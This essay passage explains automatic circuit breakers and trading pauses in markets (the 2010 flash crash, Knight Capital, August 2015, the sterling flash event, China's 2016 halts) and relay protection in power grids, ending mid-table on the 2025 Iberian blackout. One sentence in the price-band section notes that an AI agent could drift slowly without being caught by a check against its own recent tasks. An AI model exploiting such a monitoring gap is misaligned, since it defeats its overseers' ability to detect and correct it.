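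People were making decisions at many trading firms, which had automatic stops of their own. Testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee quotes the regulators' finding that firms set these stops to trigger when incoming data looked wrong, to avoid trading on false prices. On 6 May the data often were wrong. ForexLive (2010) reports that for more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities were 5 to 20 seconds late or more, so the delay could be longer than the entire E-mini pause. FOW describes how firms' systems shut down and people then had to decide whether to trade again. Stopping was a sensible safe state for each firm, but it removed buyers from the market when sellers most needed them.

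### Did the pause cause the recovery?

The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75, less than a point above its low, and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop. In May, CME Group's Duffy believed the pause had "positively influenced" the recovery. By October the company was making a stronger claim, crediting the pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally that restored equilibrium" in share trading as well. The company was also urging regulators to require similar pauses on other exchanges, which gave it a reason to emphasize the pause's benefits.

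The timing is the best evidence that the pause helped. The fall stopped at the very second of the pause, while share prices kept falling. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 and sold 40,000 contracts, more than half its total, while the price was rising, so the recovery can't be explained by the big seller leaving. Enough buyers had returned to absorb those contracts at higher prices, plausibly because an auction let them see the waiting orders.

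Duffy's testimony also weakens the claim, however. He said that when the price reached 1,056, "renewed buying from multiple firms" absorbed the selling and the price began to rise, and his account places this before the pause. In later testimony, Duffy (2010) added that the gap between the best buying and selling prices had been unusually wide for less than a millisecond. That could mean buyers were already returning, or only that the pause had cut the gap short. The CME's limit on stop orders may also have helped. It did not let a stop order in the E-mini trade more than three points below the price that triggered it, and the last one sold down exactly three points.

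As with the halts of March 2020, prices might have steadied without a pause. The SEC and CFTC (2010) told their advisers that the "rebound begins with CME Stop Logic functionality", but this describes the order of events without showing that the pause caused the rebound. Comparing the 2008 pauses with similar falls that came just short of triggering one would be a better test than studying a single afternoon. It is reasonable to believe that the pause stopped a chain of stop orders from running through a nearly empty market, but the evidence that it caused the wider recovery is thin.

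The CME has since added other pauses. In December 2018 one called Velocity Logic stopped trading in equity futures several times after the evening opening, for ten seconds each time. During these pauses the exchange accepted orders with a stated price and rejected market orders. It said this had prevented "even harder moves", according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause for S&P 500 futures when they move 3.5 per cent within an hour outside US trading hours. That gives a trader time to read the news, though probably not enough time to convene a committee.

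### Shares that kept falling

The pause covered only futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices 60 per cent or more away from those of 2:40. Many of these trades came from small investors. Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had reopened. This was possible because some dealers met their duty to quote a price by posting stub quotes, which are prices so far from the market that the dealers never expected anyone to accept them. When buyers offering realistic prices withdrew, market orders to sell were filled at the stub quotes. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. About 70 per cent of the securities involved were exchange-traded funds.

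The New York Stock Exchange had its own pause, triggered at what it called a liquidity replenishment point. If a share's price moved too fast, the exchange stopped automatic trading in it for a time so that more orders could arrive. According to the SEC and CFTC, these pauses became more frequent between 2:00 and 2:30 p.m., just before the crash, and in hindsight were an early sign that buyers were becoming scarce. But the same shares traded on many other exchanges and private venues that did not have to slow down. A seller in a hurry could send an order to one of those, where fewer buyers might be waiting.

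Duffy told Congress that this mismatch had made the fall in some shares worse. The regulators' preliminary report mentions both that view and the opposite one, that slow mode gathered buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The times for three shares in *"Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010* (2011) are consistent with both views. Accenture entered slow mode at 2:46:10 and reached its low 104 seconds later. Another share reached its low 83 seconds after entering slow mode, but the third had reached its low almost five minutes before entering it. These times show that slow mode on one exchange could not keep a share from trading at one cent elsewhere, but they cannot show what would have happened without slow mode.

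Another rule let exchanges stop sending orders to any exchange that repeatedly failed to answer within one second. In the minutes before 2:40, two exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, which listed nearly all exchange-traded funds. The preliminary report raised the possibility that this left the funds with fewer buyers.

### Single-stock pauses and price bands

Regulators responded by introducing a pause in trading for individual shares that applied across all venues. In their May report, the CFTC and SEC staff wrote that it should give "all available sources of liquidity (both manual and automated)" time to arrive. The first version began in June 2010 and covered the shares in the S&P 500. If one of them moved 10 per cent within five minutes, its main exchange stopped trading in it for five minutes and every other venue had to do the same. The weakness of this rule was that a trade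 had to take place at a bad price to trigger the pause, so a single mistaken trade could halt a share that was otherwise trading normally.

The exchanges began to replace these pauses in April 2013 with a plan called "limit up-limit down". It sets a moving band around each share's recent price and forbids trades outside the band. A pause follows only if the price gets stuck at the edge. The plan became permanent in 2019, and the figures below follow the terms set then, which the exchanges can amend. For a large company's share that has averaged $100 over the past five minutes, the band is 5 per cent either side:

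| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| The five-minute average is $100 | No venue may trade the share below $95 or above $105 |
| Selling pushes the lowest asking price down to $95 | A 15-second "limit state" begins, and trades at $95 can continue |
| Within 15 seconds, buyers take every share on offer at $95 or the sellers withdraw | Ordinary trading continues with no pause |
| Shares are still on offer at $95 after 15 seconds | The main exchange declares a five-minute pause on all venues |
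| The pause ends | The main exchange holds a reopening auction, and new bands form around its price |

For most smaller companies' shares priced at $100, the band is 10 per cent, or $90 to $110. The large company's band widens to 10 per cent in the last 25 minutes of the day.

Under the 2010 rule, the $100 share would have had to trade at $90 before trading paused. With the bands, nobody can sell it below $95, let alone for one cent. The 15-second wait also distinguishes a drop caused by one large order from continued selling, which the 2010 rule treated alike. Computers can usually fill the single order in that time, and trading carries on. If the selling continues, trading pauses for five minutes, 60 times as long as the E-mini pause, which may give people enough time to check for news about the company.

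The band follows the price, so it misses slow falls. If a share loses $1 a minute, its five-minute average stays about $2.50 above the current price, and the price never reaches the lower band. The share can fall from $100 to $90 in ten minutes without a pause. A designer who wants to ignore gradual, well-informed selling will accept this, but the same limitation lets an AI agent drift slowly without being detected by a comparison with its own last 20 tasks. The bands also depend on reopening auctions that work for hundreds of shares at once, and in August 2015 the auctions did not.

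### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without an automatic stop

All these pauses respond to price movements, which were a poor way to detect the fault inside Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight, a broker, handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

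Knight had written new software so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program that started that morning. A technician copied the software to seven of the eight servers that sent out orders but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a marker that had once switched that code on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that the old code used to track when an order was complete, and had not tested the code again. When customers' orders with that marker reached the eighth server, it sent orders to the market and kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled.

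Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the old code in an error message. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits for each account, did not raise alarms automatically and lagged when trading was heavy.

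Knight's staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then ran the old code and began to repeat orders too. The guess was reasonable for people under pressure, and it would have cost Knight nothing if trading had been stopped. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

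The account with the growing position had a limit of $2 million, but nothing happened when a position crossed it. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they grew by roughly $2.5 million a second, and a stop linked to the limit would have fired in the first second. A limit that low might have caused false trips on busy days, since the account also held legitimate trades for short periods. A stop set at 100 times the limit would still have fired within about a minute and a half. One of Knight's trading groups already used an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

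Price-based pauses were less suited to this fault. According to the SEC order, 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight made over half of the trades, but the moves took place over 45 minutes, and the single-stock pause was triggered by a 10 per cent move within five minutes. A simple comparison of the orders leaving Knight's system with those entering it would have detected the fault at once, but Knight had no such check.

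### Limits and kill switches inside firms

The rule that Knight broke was already in force. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, six months after the flash crash, and it requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to maintain controls that:

- block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- block orders that are clearly mistaken in price or size, or that look like duplicates.

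Firms must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The reviews and certificate had not prevented the loss, partly because Knight mostly listed its existing controls and did not consider what would happen if the order system itself failed. After a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data in a live market and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight had fixed only that particular mistake.

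The European Union goes further on kill switches. Since 2018 it has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once, and trading venues must have a similar control. A kill switch would have helped Knight only if somebody had used it, and the staff who saw the position growing spent the time looking for the cause. The American limits act automatically, which suits a fault that costs $10 million a minute. But cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, and its loss came from those.

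## Trading halts that made matters worse: August 2015 and January 2016

The price bands that US exchanges adopted after the flash crash paused hundreds of securities within minutes on Monday 24 August 2015. They set off 1,278 pauses that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares or other assets and whose own shares trade on an exchange all day. The 327 products averaged more than three pauses each. In 2025 the entire US market averaged 43 pauses a day, according to the *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Operating Committee, which runs the price bands.

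In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide trading halt. The halt closed the stock market early on two of the rule's first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. In both the United States and China, the pauses triggered at their set limits. They caused trouble because people and programs reacted badly to missing prices in the United States and to the prospect of being unable to sell in China.

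### The opening on 24 August

By the morning of August 24, 2015, fears of a Chinese slowdown had already pushed share prices down around the world. The main account of that morning is *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a research note by SEC staff, whose summary is reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. E-mini futures on the S&P 500 fell by their overnight limit of 5 per cent, and trading in them paused from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, a large fund that tracks the index, opened at 9:30, 5.2 per cent below Friday's close. It was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35 but had risen above its opening price by 9:40.

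The NYSE opens its shares partly by hand on volatile days, which takes time. By 9:35 it had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies, and by 9:45 it had opened 86 per cent. The other shares could trade on rival venues, but S&P Dow Jones Indices generally used prices from each share's main exchange, so the published index included Friday's closing price for every share that the NYSE had not yet opened.

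Because the published index relied on old data, it never showed a fall of more than 5.2 per cent, although SPY's holdings had lost 8 per cent at live prices. The market-wide halt is triggered by a 7 per cent fall in the published index, so it was not triggered. It is hard to tell whether a halt would have helped. A fifteen-minute halt at 9:35 would have let the NYSE open trading in most of its remaining shares, but it would also have interrupted a recovery that was about to begin.

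### Why nobody could price the funds

Dealers keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. They buy the fund and sell the basket of holdings when the fund is cheaper, and do the reverse when it is more expensive. To do this, they need to know what the basket is worth and be able to trade it. A speaker at a traders' conference, quoted by Markets Media, said that a fund can trade far from the value of its holdings when the underlying market is disorderly or dealers withdraw.

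Suppose a fund's holdings were worth $100 on Friday. Half of them by value have since opened 10 per cent down, and the other half have not opened and are still valued at Friday's prices. The published value of the basket is therefore $95. The fund is really worth $90 if the unopened half will also open 10 per cent down, and $85 if it will open 20 per cent down. A dealer who buys the fund cannot easily sell the unopened shares to cover the risk, so he bids $80 or does not bid at all. A market order to sell the fund then trades at whatever bid is left.

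Many such orders arrived that morning. Trading in exchange-traded products just after the open ran at least 400 per cent above normal, while the orders waiting near the current price were more than 90 per cent below normal. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) tested what predicted a pause in a sample of 926 funds. Funds in the top quarter for increases in trading were seven times as likely to pause as those in the bottom quarter, and funds that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the least. The strongest predictor was correlation with the S&P 500, for which the same ratio was 21. This is plausible, because investors who want to get out of shares quickly probably sell the funds that best represent the whole market. A fund's size and its usual trading volume had no consistent effect. However,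 the study treats a pause as a sign of an extreme price movement, so its results cannot show whether the pauses themselves did harm.

Unopened holdings cannot fully explain why exchange-traded funds fell below the value of their holdings. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, highlights the SEC staff's case study of QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 and holds no NYSE-listed shares. All Nasdaq's shares opened on schedule, yet QQQ fell as far below the value of its holdings as a large S&P 500 fund did. Single-stock pauses in the holdings explain even less, because only 220 of the day's pauses were outside exchange-traded products, and late openings on the NYSE kept far more holdings from trading normally. Even when every holding had a price, prices were moving so fast that dealers had good reason to bid low.

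### Pauses on the way back up

Nadig also reports that about 60 per cent of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. By then buyers had returned, and the reopening rules were holding prices down.

NYSE Arca, which listed most of the funds, put collars on its reopening auctions. A collar keeps the reopening price within a set range of the last trade, to guard against an extreme price. Suppose a fund worth $100 has dropped to $70 and paused, and the collar is 5 per cent (an invented figure). The fund can reopen at no more than $73.50. If it reopens at that price, a 10 per cent price band, which applied to the larger funds before 9:45 that morning, then allows trades up to $80.85.

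| Pause | Last trade before the pause | Highest reopening price | Upper band after reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $70.00 | $73.50 | $80.85 |
| Second | $80.85 | $84.89 | $93.38 |
| Third | $93.38 | $98.05 | $107.86 |

Even if everybody agrees from the start that the fund is worth $100, it takes three pauses of at least five minutes each to reach that price, and anyone who sells at $73.50 in the first auction loses more than a quarter of the fund's value. If the band narrows to 5 per cent after the second pause, as it did for these funds at 9:45, it takes a fourth pause.

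The SEC staff, quoted in The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, found that Arca's reopening prices varied much less than those on other exchanges, but that its auctions "left many unexecuted order imbalances". The table shows the same pattern. The collar produces a moderate price at which few people will sell, so the other buyers are left waiting. When trading resumes, those buyers push the price straight to the band.

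The fund industry's association, ICI, argued that the halts had worked but the reopenings had failed because the exchanges' rules were not coordinated. ICI had a reason to blame the exchanges, since the alternative was to blame the design of its members' funds, but it was largely right about the reopenings. However, a halt can't be judged separately from its reopening, because the first halt in each fund could do little good if the auction that ended it led directly to the second.

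### What changed

In November 2017 the exchanges changed both the bands and the auctions, as the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) describes. After a pause, no venue may now resume trading until the share's main exchange has held a reopening auction, so that buyers and sellers meet in one place. The main exchanges also agreed to extend an auction that does not produce a price within its collar, and to widen the collar with each extension. The fund in the example would stay in one long auction instead of trading at $73.50 and stopping again. It might not reopen any sooner, but nobody would have to sell at absurd prices in the meantime.

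In 2019 the SEC approved another change, which ended the doubling of the bands' width during the first 15 minutes of the day. The extra width was meant to allow for rough trading after the open, but the exchanges found a disproportionate number of pauses at or just after 9:45, when the bands narrowed. A share whose price had moved 7 per cent could be inside its band at 9:44 and stuck at the edge a minute later without moving any further, so the scheduled narrowing could itself cause a false trip.

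The exchanges removed the wider opening bands, although their own historical data suggested that pauses at the open might quadruple for shares and triple for exchange-traded products. They expected traders to adapt by quoting closer to the market. The LULD Operating Committee reported that 17 per cent of all pauses in 2025 still occurred in the first 15 minutes of trading, but concluded that the bands needed no recalibration. The committee consists of the exchanges and the brokers' regulatory body, so it is assessing its own rule. The larger funds now pause very rarely on ordinary days, but that is little evidence of how the new auctions would cope with another day like 24 August 2015.

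### Sterling on 7 October 2016

Currencies have no main exchange and no pause that covers every venue. Banks and trading firms trade directly with one another and on many electronic platforms, and the CME also offers sterling futures. Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9 per cent against the dollar in under a minute. *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by a committee of central banks at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reconstructs what happened in both the currency market and the futures market.

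| London time | Sterling futures on the CME | Sterling on other platforms |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 to 00:07:11 | Trading normally | Falls from $1.2600 to $1.2494 |
| 00:07:15 | Ten-second pause after a sharp two-second move | Reaches $1.24, and the gap between buying and selling prices widens |
| 00:07:29 | Reach the daily limit of $1.2217, and no trade below it can take place | Still falling |
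| 00:07:34 | Held at the limit | Reaches $1.20, and buy orders run out on several platforms |
| 00:07:41 | Held at the limit | Trades at $1.1491 |
| 00:09:29 | Two-minute halt | Few orders waiting |
| 00:11:57 | Second ten-second pause | Recovering unevenly |

The futures traded freely for only 32 of the 292 seconds between the start of the first pause and the end of the last. The pauses affected trading elsewhere because some dealers' programs used the futures price to guide their own quotes and the futures themselves as a hedge. When the price disappeared or stopped moving, these programs quoted more cautiously or stopped quoting. Other programs relied on those quotes. Firms withdrew for two to 30 minutes, and many needed a manager to override the stop before they could resume. At that hour, the staff on duty at some firms were poorly placed to take over because they had little experience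 of sterling and low limits on the risk they could take.

The evidence against the futures halt is circumstantial. BIS says the halt "may have" amplified the fall, but that its effect, if any, cannot be separated from that of the price movement just before it. A rival explanation is that banks that had sold options on sterling needed to sell more pounds as the price fell. Their potential selling, together with clients' orders, came to about £3.5 billion, while total trading on the CME and the main platform studied was just over £2 billion in those ten minutes. The pressure to sell was heaviest as sterling dropped through $1.24, which was also its price when the CME paused, so the two possible causes occurred in almost the same second.

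Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, estimated from sterling's past responses to order imbalances that the observed selling should have moved the price by between 1.03 and 2.87 per cent. That range can account for the pound's 1.8 per cent loss in the first 15 seconds, but not for the full fall, so something else must have reduced the number of buyers. In *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, the FCA, the British regulator, later pointed to banks and other dealers leaving the market. Noss and his colleagues list the futures halt among the possible reasons for this, but add that it is difficult to know how much weight each deserves.

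BIS compares the episode with 24 August 2015, because in both cases some venues had halts and others did not. When one venue pauses, any others that rely on its price lose information they need to keep trading. The designers of a pause can try to extend it to every connected market, which is hard for a global currency, or keep publishing an indicative price while trading is stopped.

### China's four-day rule

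After violent price movements in 2015, the China Securities Regulatory Commission introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall would close the market for the day. The circuit breaker lasted only briefly, as Chen and colleagues describe.

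The rule took effect on Monday 4 January, when weak manufacturing figures added to the selling. The index fell 5 per cent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the index's loss reached 7 per cent and the market closed for the day. On Thursday 7 January the index hit both limits again, in a session that lasted about 30 minutes, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT Sloan, called it "clearly not a successful experiment" in an article published by the school.

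The 15-minute halt gave Chinese investors enough time to notice the fall, understand the rule and decide what to do, but the rule encouraged them to sell quickly. When trading resumed, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who might need to sell that day had a reason to do it at once. Giving people more time to decide doesn't help if thinking it over leads each of them to do something that harms them all.

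### The magnet effect in simple numbers

This pull towards a halt is called the magnet effect, and it can occur without panic. Suppose the index closed at 100 yesterday and reopens at 95 after the first halt, and trading will end for the day if it falls to 93. An investor wants to sell her shares before tomorrow's opening, preferably gradually. Selling them all now would cost her an extra 1 yuan a share because a hurried sale gets a worse price, while being locked in until tomorrow would cost her 4 yuan a share. She is better off selling now if the chance of closure is above one in four.

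When the index is at 95, she puts that chance at 20 per cent and waits. Other people's sales then take the index to 94, so she raises her estimate to 40 per cent and sells too. Her sale brings the index a little closer to 93, and the next investor, who was willing to wait at 94, is no longer willing to, even though nobody has learned anything new about the companies.

If the market closed only after falling to 80, a closure would be very unlikely when it stood at 95 or 94, and she would wait in both cases. If the second limit stopped trading for only 15 minutes, being locked in might cost her 0.5 yuan instead of 4. Selling early would cost her more than that, so she would have no reason to hurry even if a halt were certain.

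### A model in which nobody panics

Chen and colleagues work out the same logic for a whole market. They deliberately leave out the flaws usually cited to justify halts, such as hidden information or a shortage of dealers. Their model has two kinds of investor, A and B, and one share that makes a single payment at the end of the day. News arrives continuously and moves the expected payment up or down. A correctly believes that the expected payment grows at rate μ. B believes the rate is μ + δ, where δ rises after good news, falls after bad news and gradually returns to its usual level. The two trade because they disagree, and the more optimistic one borrows from the other to buy more of the share. The disagreement can also represent a difference in how much risk each can bear, in which case trading lets them share risk.

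Both investors maximise the expected logarithm of their final wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so neither will accept any risk of losing everything. Without a halt, the share price is an average, weighted by each side's wealth, of the price if everyone agreed with A and the price if everyone agreed with B.

The halt rule closes the market for the rest of the day once the price has fallen by a fraction α from its opening level, S₀, that is, when it reaches (1 − α)S₀. This takes away the chance to adjust a position as news arrives, with the following consequences:

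1. An optimist who has borrowed to buy shares can normally sell some of them when bad news comes. Once the market has closed he can't, and further bad news could leave him unable to repay. He therefore has to give up his borrowing by the time the market closes.
2. The pessimist must then hold shares that the optimist would otherwise have bought. The price has to fall until the pessimist is willing to hold them, so his view alone sets the closing price, however little of the wealth he owns.
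3. Both sides see this coming. As the price nears the limit, the optimist reduces his borrowing in advance. Bad news now lowers the price twice, once because the payment looks smaller and once because the pessimist's price has become more likely. Volatility rises for that reason.

The effect is strongest close to the limit and early in the day, when a closure would last longest. It is also stronger when pessimists own a smaller share of the wealth. If the optimist's price is $100, the pessimist's is $90, and pessimists own half the wealth, the price without a halt is about $95 and drops about $5 at closure, to the pessimist's price. If they own a tenth, the price without a halt is about $99 and drops about $9.

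Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect as the amount by which the rule raises the probability that the price will reach the limit within a given time. The effect is close to zero when the price is far from the limit. It grows as the price approaches, then disappears very close to the limit, where the price would almost certainly have reached that level without the rule. A regulator who sets the limit using data from before halts existed will therefore underestimate how often it will be triggered, and may set it too tight.

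In the model, a tighter limit reduces the typical gap between the day's highest and lowest prices because trading stops, but it increases moment-to-moment price movement while the market is open. Researchers could therefore honestly reach opposite conclusions about whether the same halt calmed the market, depending on which of these they measured.

In the 2017 draft, a halt always does harm because it prevents investors from sharing risk. Chen and colleagues published the 2024 version with Hao Xing as a fourth author. In that version, a halt makes people worse off on the whole if most trading shares risk, but it can leave them better off if much of the trading is speculation on mistaken beliefs, because it stops them from making bets they would regret. On the morning of a crash, a regulator would find it hard to tell which kind of trading dominates.

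In the model, a halt lasts until the end of the day, so the model describes China's second limit much better than it describes a 15-minute pause. It accounts for the harm halts do, but the only benefit it includes is preventing bad bets. It leaves out the main benefit that Greenwald and Stein claimed for halts, which is that buyers return once they can see the waiting orders.

### How strong is the evidence?

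China's two closures look like the magnet effect, but they could have happened without it. On 4 January, bad news was driving prices down, and sell orders had 15 minutes to build up during the first halt. That alone could explain the further fall of two percentage points in seven minutes. Isolating the magnet effect would require knowing how prices would have moved with no limit ahead. The 2024 paper reports that its empirical analysis supports the model's predictions, including rising volatility, a surge in trading near the limit and a growing tilt towards large falls. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues examined price discovery, volatility and traders' behaviour on the two days and judged the halts unfavourably. Still, two days of trading under a new rule are limited evidence for a general law.

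The American evidence is more mixed. The accounts trading firms gave SEC staff of October 1997 fit a magnet effect better than the price record does. The near miss of 11 March 2020 is evidence against only the strongest version of the claim, because a magnet effect makes a halt more likely, but not certain.

The single-stock bands provide far more cases. In 2025 prices reached the edge of a band and started the 15-second countdown 97,195 times, and only about 11 per cent of those countdowns ended in a pause. In earlier analyses cited by the SEC, more than 90 per cent of countdowns ended within five seconds. If traders were desperate to sell before a pause, more sell orders at the edge should go unfilled. These figures cannot show whether prices moved towards the band faster because it was there, and nearly all the cases involve a single stock and no wider crisis. They suggest that a five-minute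 pause is too short for many people to fear.

The magnet effect is probably real when prices are near a limit that could close the market for the day, and weak when reaching the limit would cause at most a short pause.

### Distance, length and the choice of trigger

China's design also looks unlucky when compared with 1997, because it nearly repeated one the United States had already abandoned. The 1997 percentages are the point limits as a share of the previous close.

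| Rule | First limit | Second limit | Gap, in percentage points | Effect of the second limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.6 | One hour, which ended the day |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 | Closed for the day |
| US since 2012 | 7% | 13% | 6 | 15 minutes |

The first two rules had narrow gaps between limits, and on all three days when prices hit the first limit, they hit the second soon after trading resumed. Under the current US rule, prices have hit the first limit on four days and never the second. The distance between limits and the length of the second halt changed together, so these few days aren't enough to tell which matters more. In the model both should matter, and so should the kind of investor. People who have borrowed to buy shares fear a closure most, because they cannot reduce their debts while it lasts. A market with many such investors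 needs wider limits or shorter halts than a market of long-term owners.

Triggering halts on volatility instead of on the fall since the previous close would also weaken the magnet effect. A halt might fire, for instance, when prices over the last few minutes have swung five times as much as usual. Sellers would then have no fixed price to race towards, and a slow, orderly fall of 7 per cent would not stop the market. But they could still watch volatility rise and guess that a halt was near. If the halt were long enough to frighten them, they would sell early and push volatility closer to the trigger, so the length of the halt would still matter. The CME's ten-second pause in sterling worked on a similar principle, responding to a sharp move within two seconds, and it fired promptly, but the pound kept falling everywhere else.

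## Power grids: automatic disconnections that contain a fault or spread it

A stock exchange can stop all trading for 15 minutes and reopen with an auction, but an electricity grid can't pause this way because stopping it causes a blackout and restarting it takes hours. Grids instead rely on thousands of small automatic disconnections, each of which removes one faulty line, generator or customer so that everything else can keep running. This usually works well, but in April 2025 one disconnection led to another until mainland Spain and Portugal had no electricity, and in Northern Virginia large groups of data centres have disconnected from the grid at the same time at least three times since July 2024.

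### Relays, balance and load shedding

On a high-voltage line, a protective relay takes measurements and operates a separate circuit breaker. The simplest relays compare the current with a limit, as a household breaker does. Others measure voltage or frequency, and a common type divides voltage by current. During a short circuit the voltage drops and the current surges, so this ratio falls, and it falls further the closer the fault is. The relay can therefore act at once on a fault on its own line and wait before acting on a more distant one, so that relays nearer the fault have time to clear it.

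Relays have to be fast because the current in a short circuit can wreck equipment. A short circuit also lowers the voltage, which keeps nearby generators from delivering their power. Their turbines keep driving them, so they speed up and can fall out of step with the rest of the grid in well under a second. In Virginia in July 2024, relays and breakers cleared six short circuits in 42 to 66 milliseconds each (about two and a half to four cycles of the alternating current), too quickly for a person to have approved each disconnection first.

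Power lines store almost no energy, so generators must supply as much as customers use at every moment. If they supply less, the difference comes from the energy of their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe or 60 in North America. If they supply too much, the frequency rises. Generators also disconnect automatically to avoid damage when the frequency strays too far from normal, which makes a shortage worse. A grid that is short of power therefore cannot be left in that condition while people decide what to do.

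Automatic load shedding offers a graded alternative to a full stop. Relays watch the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers in steps until supply and demand match again. European rules start the steps at 49 Hz and end them at 48. Suppose a grid serving 30,000 megawatts (MW) of demand loses 4,000 MW of generation, and each step cuts off 1,500 MW of customers (invented figures):

| Frequency | Customers cut off so far | Remaining shortage |
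|---|---|---|
| 49.0 Hz | 1,500 MW | 2,500 MW |
| 48.8 Hz | 3,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 48.6 Hz | 4,500 MW | None, and the frequency begins to recover |

Customers using 25,500 MW, or 85 per cent of the total, never lose power. In a real case in Britain in August 2019, a sudden shortage of generation cut off more than a million customers for nearly an hour, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). The rest of the country kept its supply. The method assumes that the emergency will show up as low frequency and that removing demand will help, but neither assumption held in Spain.

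### August 2003: no alarms, then no time

An earlier blackout shows how relays can spread a fault. Early in the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the control-room alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, failed without the operators noticing. Between about 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three major lines sagged into trees, and relays correctly disconnected each one, shifting its power onto other lines.

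Shortly before 4:06 p.m., a relay disconnected another main line that had no short circuit. The line was carrying so much current at such a low voltage that the ratio of the two resembled what a distant short circuit would produce. Over about the next seven minutes, relays disconnected lines and generators across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

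The operators had about an hour between the first line's disconnection and the false trip. The American and Canadian task force that investigated thought that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron during that hour might have prevented the blackout. But the operators' alarms were not working, so they did not know they needed to act. Once the relays began to wrongly register heavy load as a fault, events moved too fast for anyone to intervene.

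### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Excessive voltage caused the Iberian blackout. Besides the power that does useful work, alternating current carries reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it. Feeding reactive power into the grid raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. High-voltage lines feed in reactive power when they are lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise at those times. Operators counter this with generators that can absorb reactive power and with shunt reactors, which are large coils built to absorb it.

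ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts led by engineers from two operators unaffected by the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) does not attribute the blackout to a single cause. The voltage began to swing noticeably at about 10:30 a.m. Shortly after noon, power, voltage and frequency oscillated across the peninsula, and a second oscillation involving much of the continent followed at 12:19. Spanish and French operators damped both by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines. These were the agreed measures for oscillations, but they also raised the voltage because they left the lines more lightly loaded.

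Most Spanish solar and wind plants made the voltage harder to control because the rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 after cutting its output to 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and the voltage climbed. The table combines that account with ENTSO-E's and the second-by-second timings in Modern Power Systems.

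| Local time | Event | Power involved |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants disconnect or cut output | 208 MW |
| Same period | Net demand on local networks rises, perhaps because rooftop solar disconnects | About 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
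| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts | |
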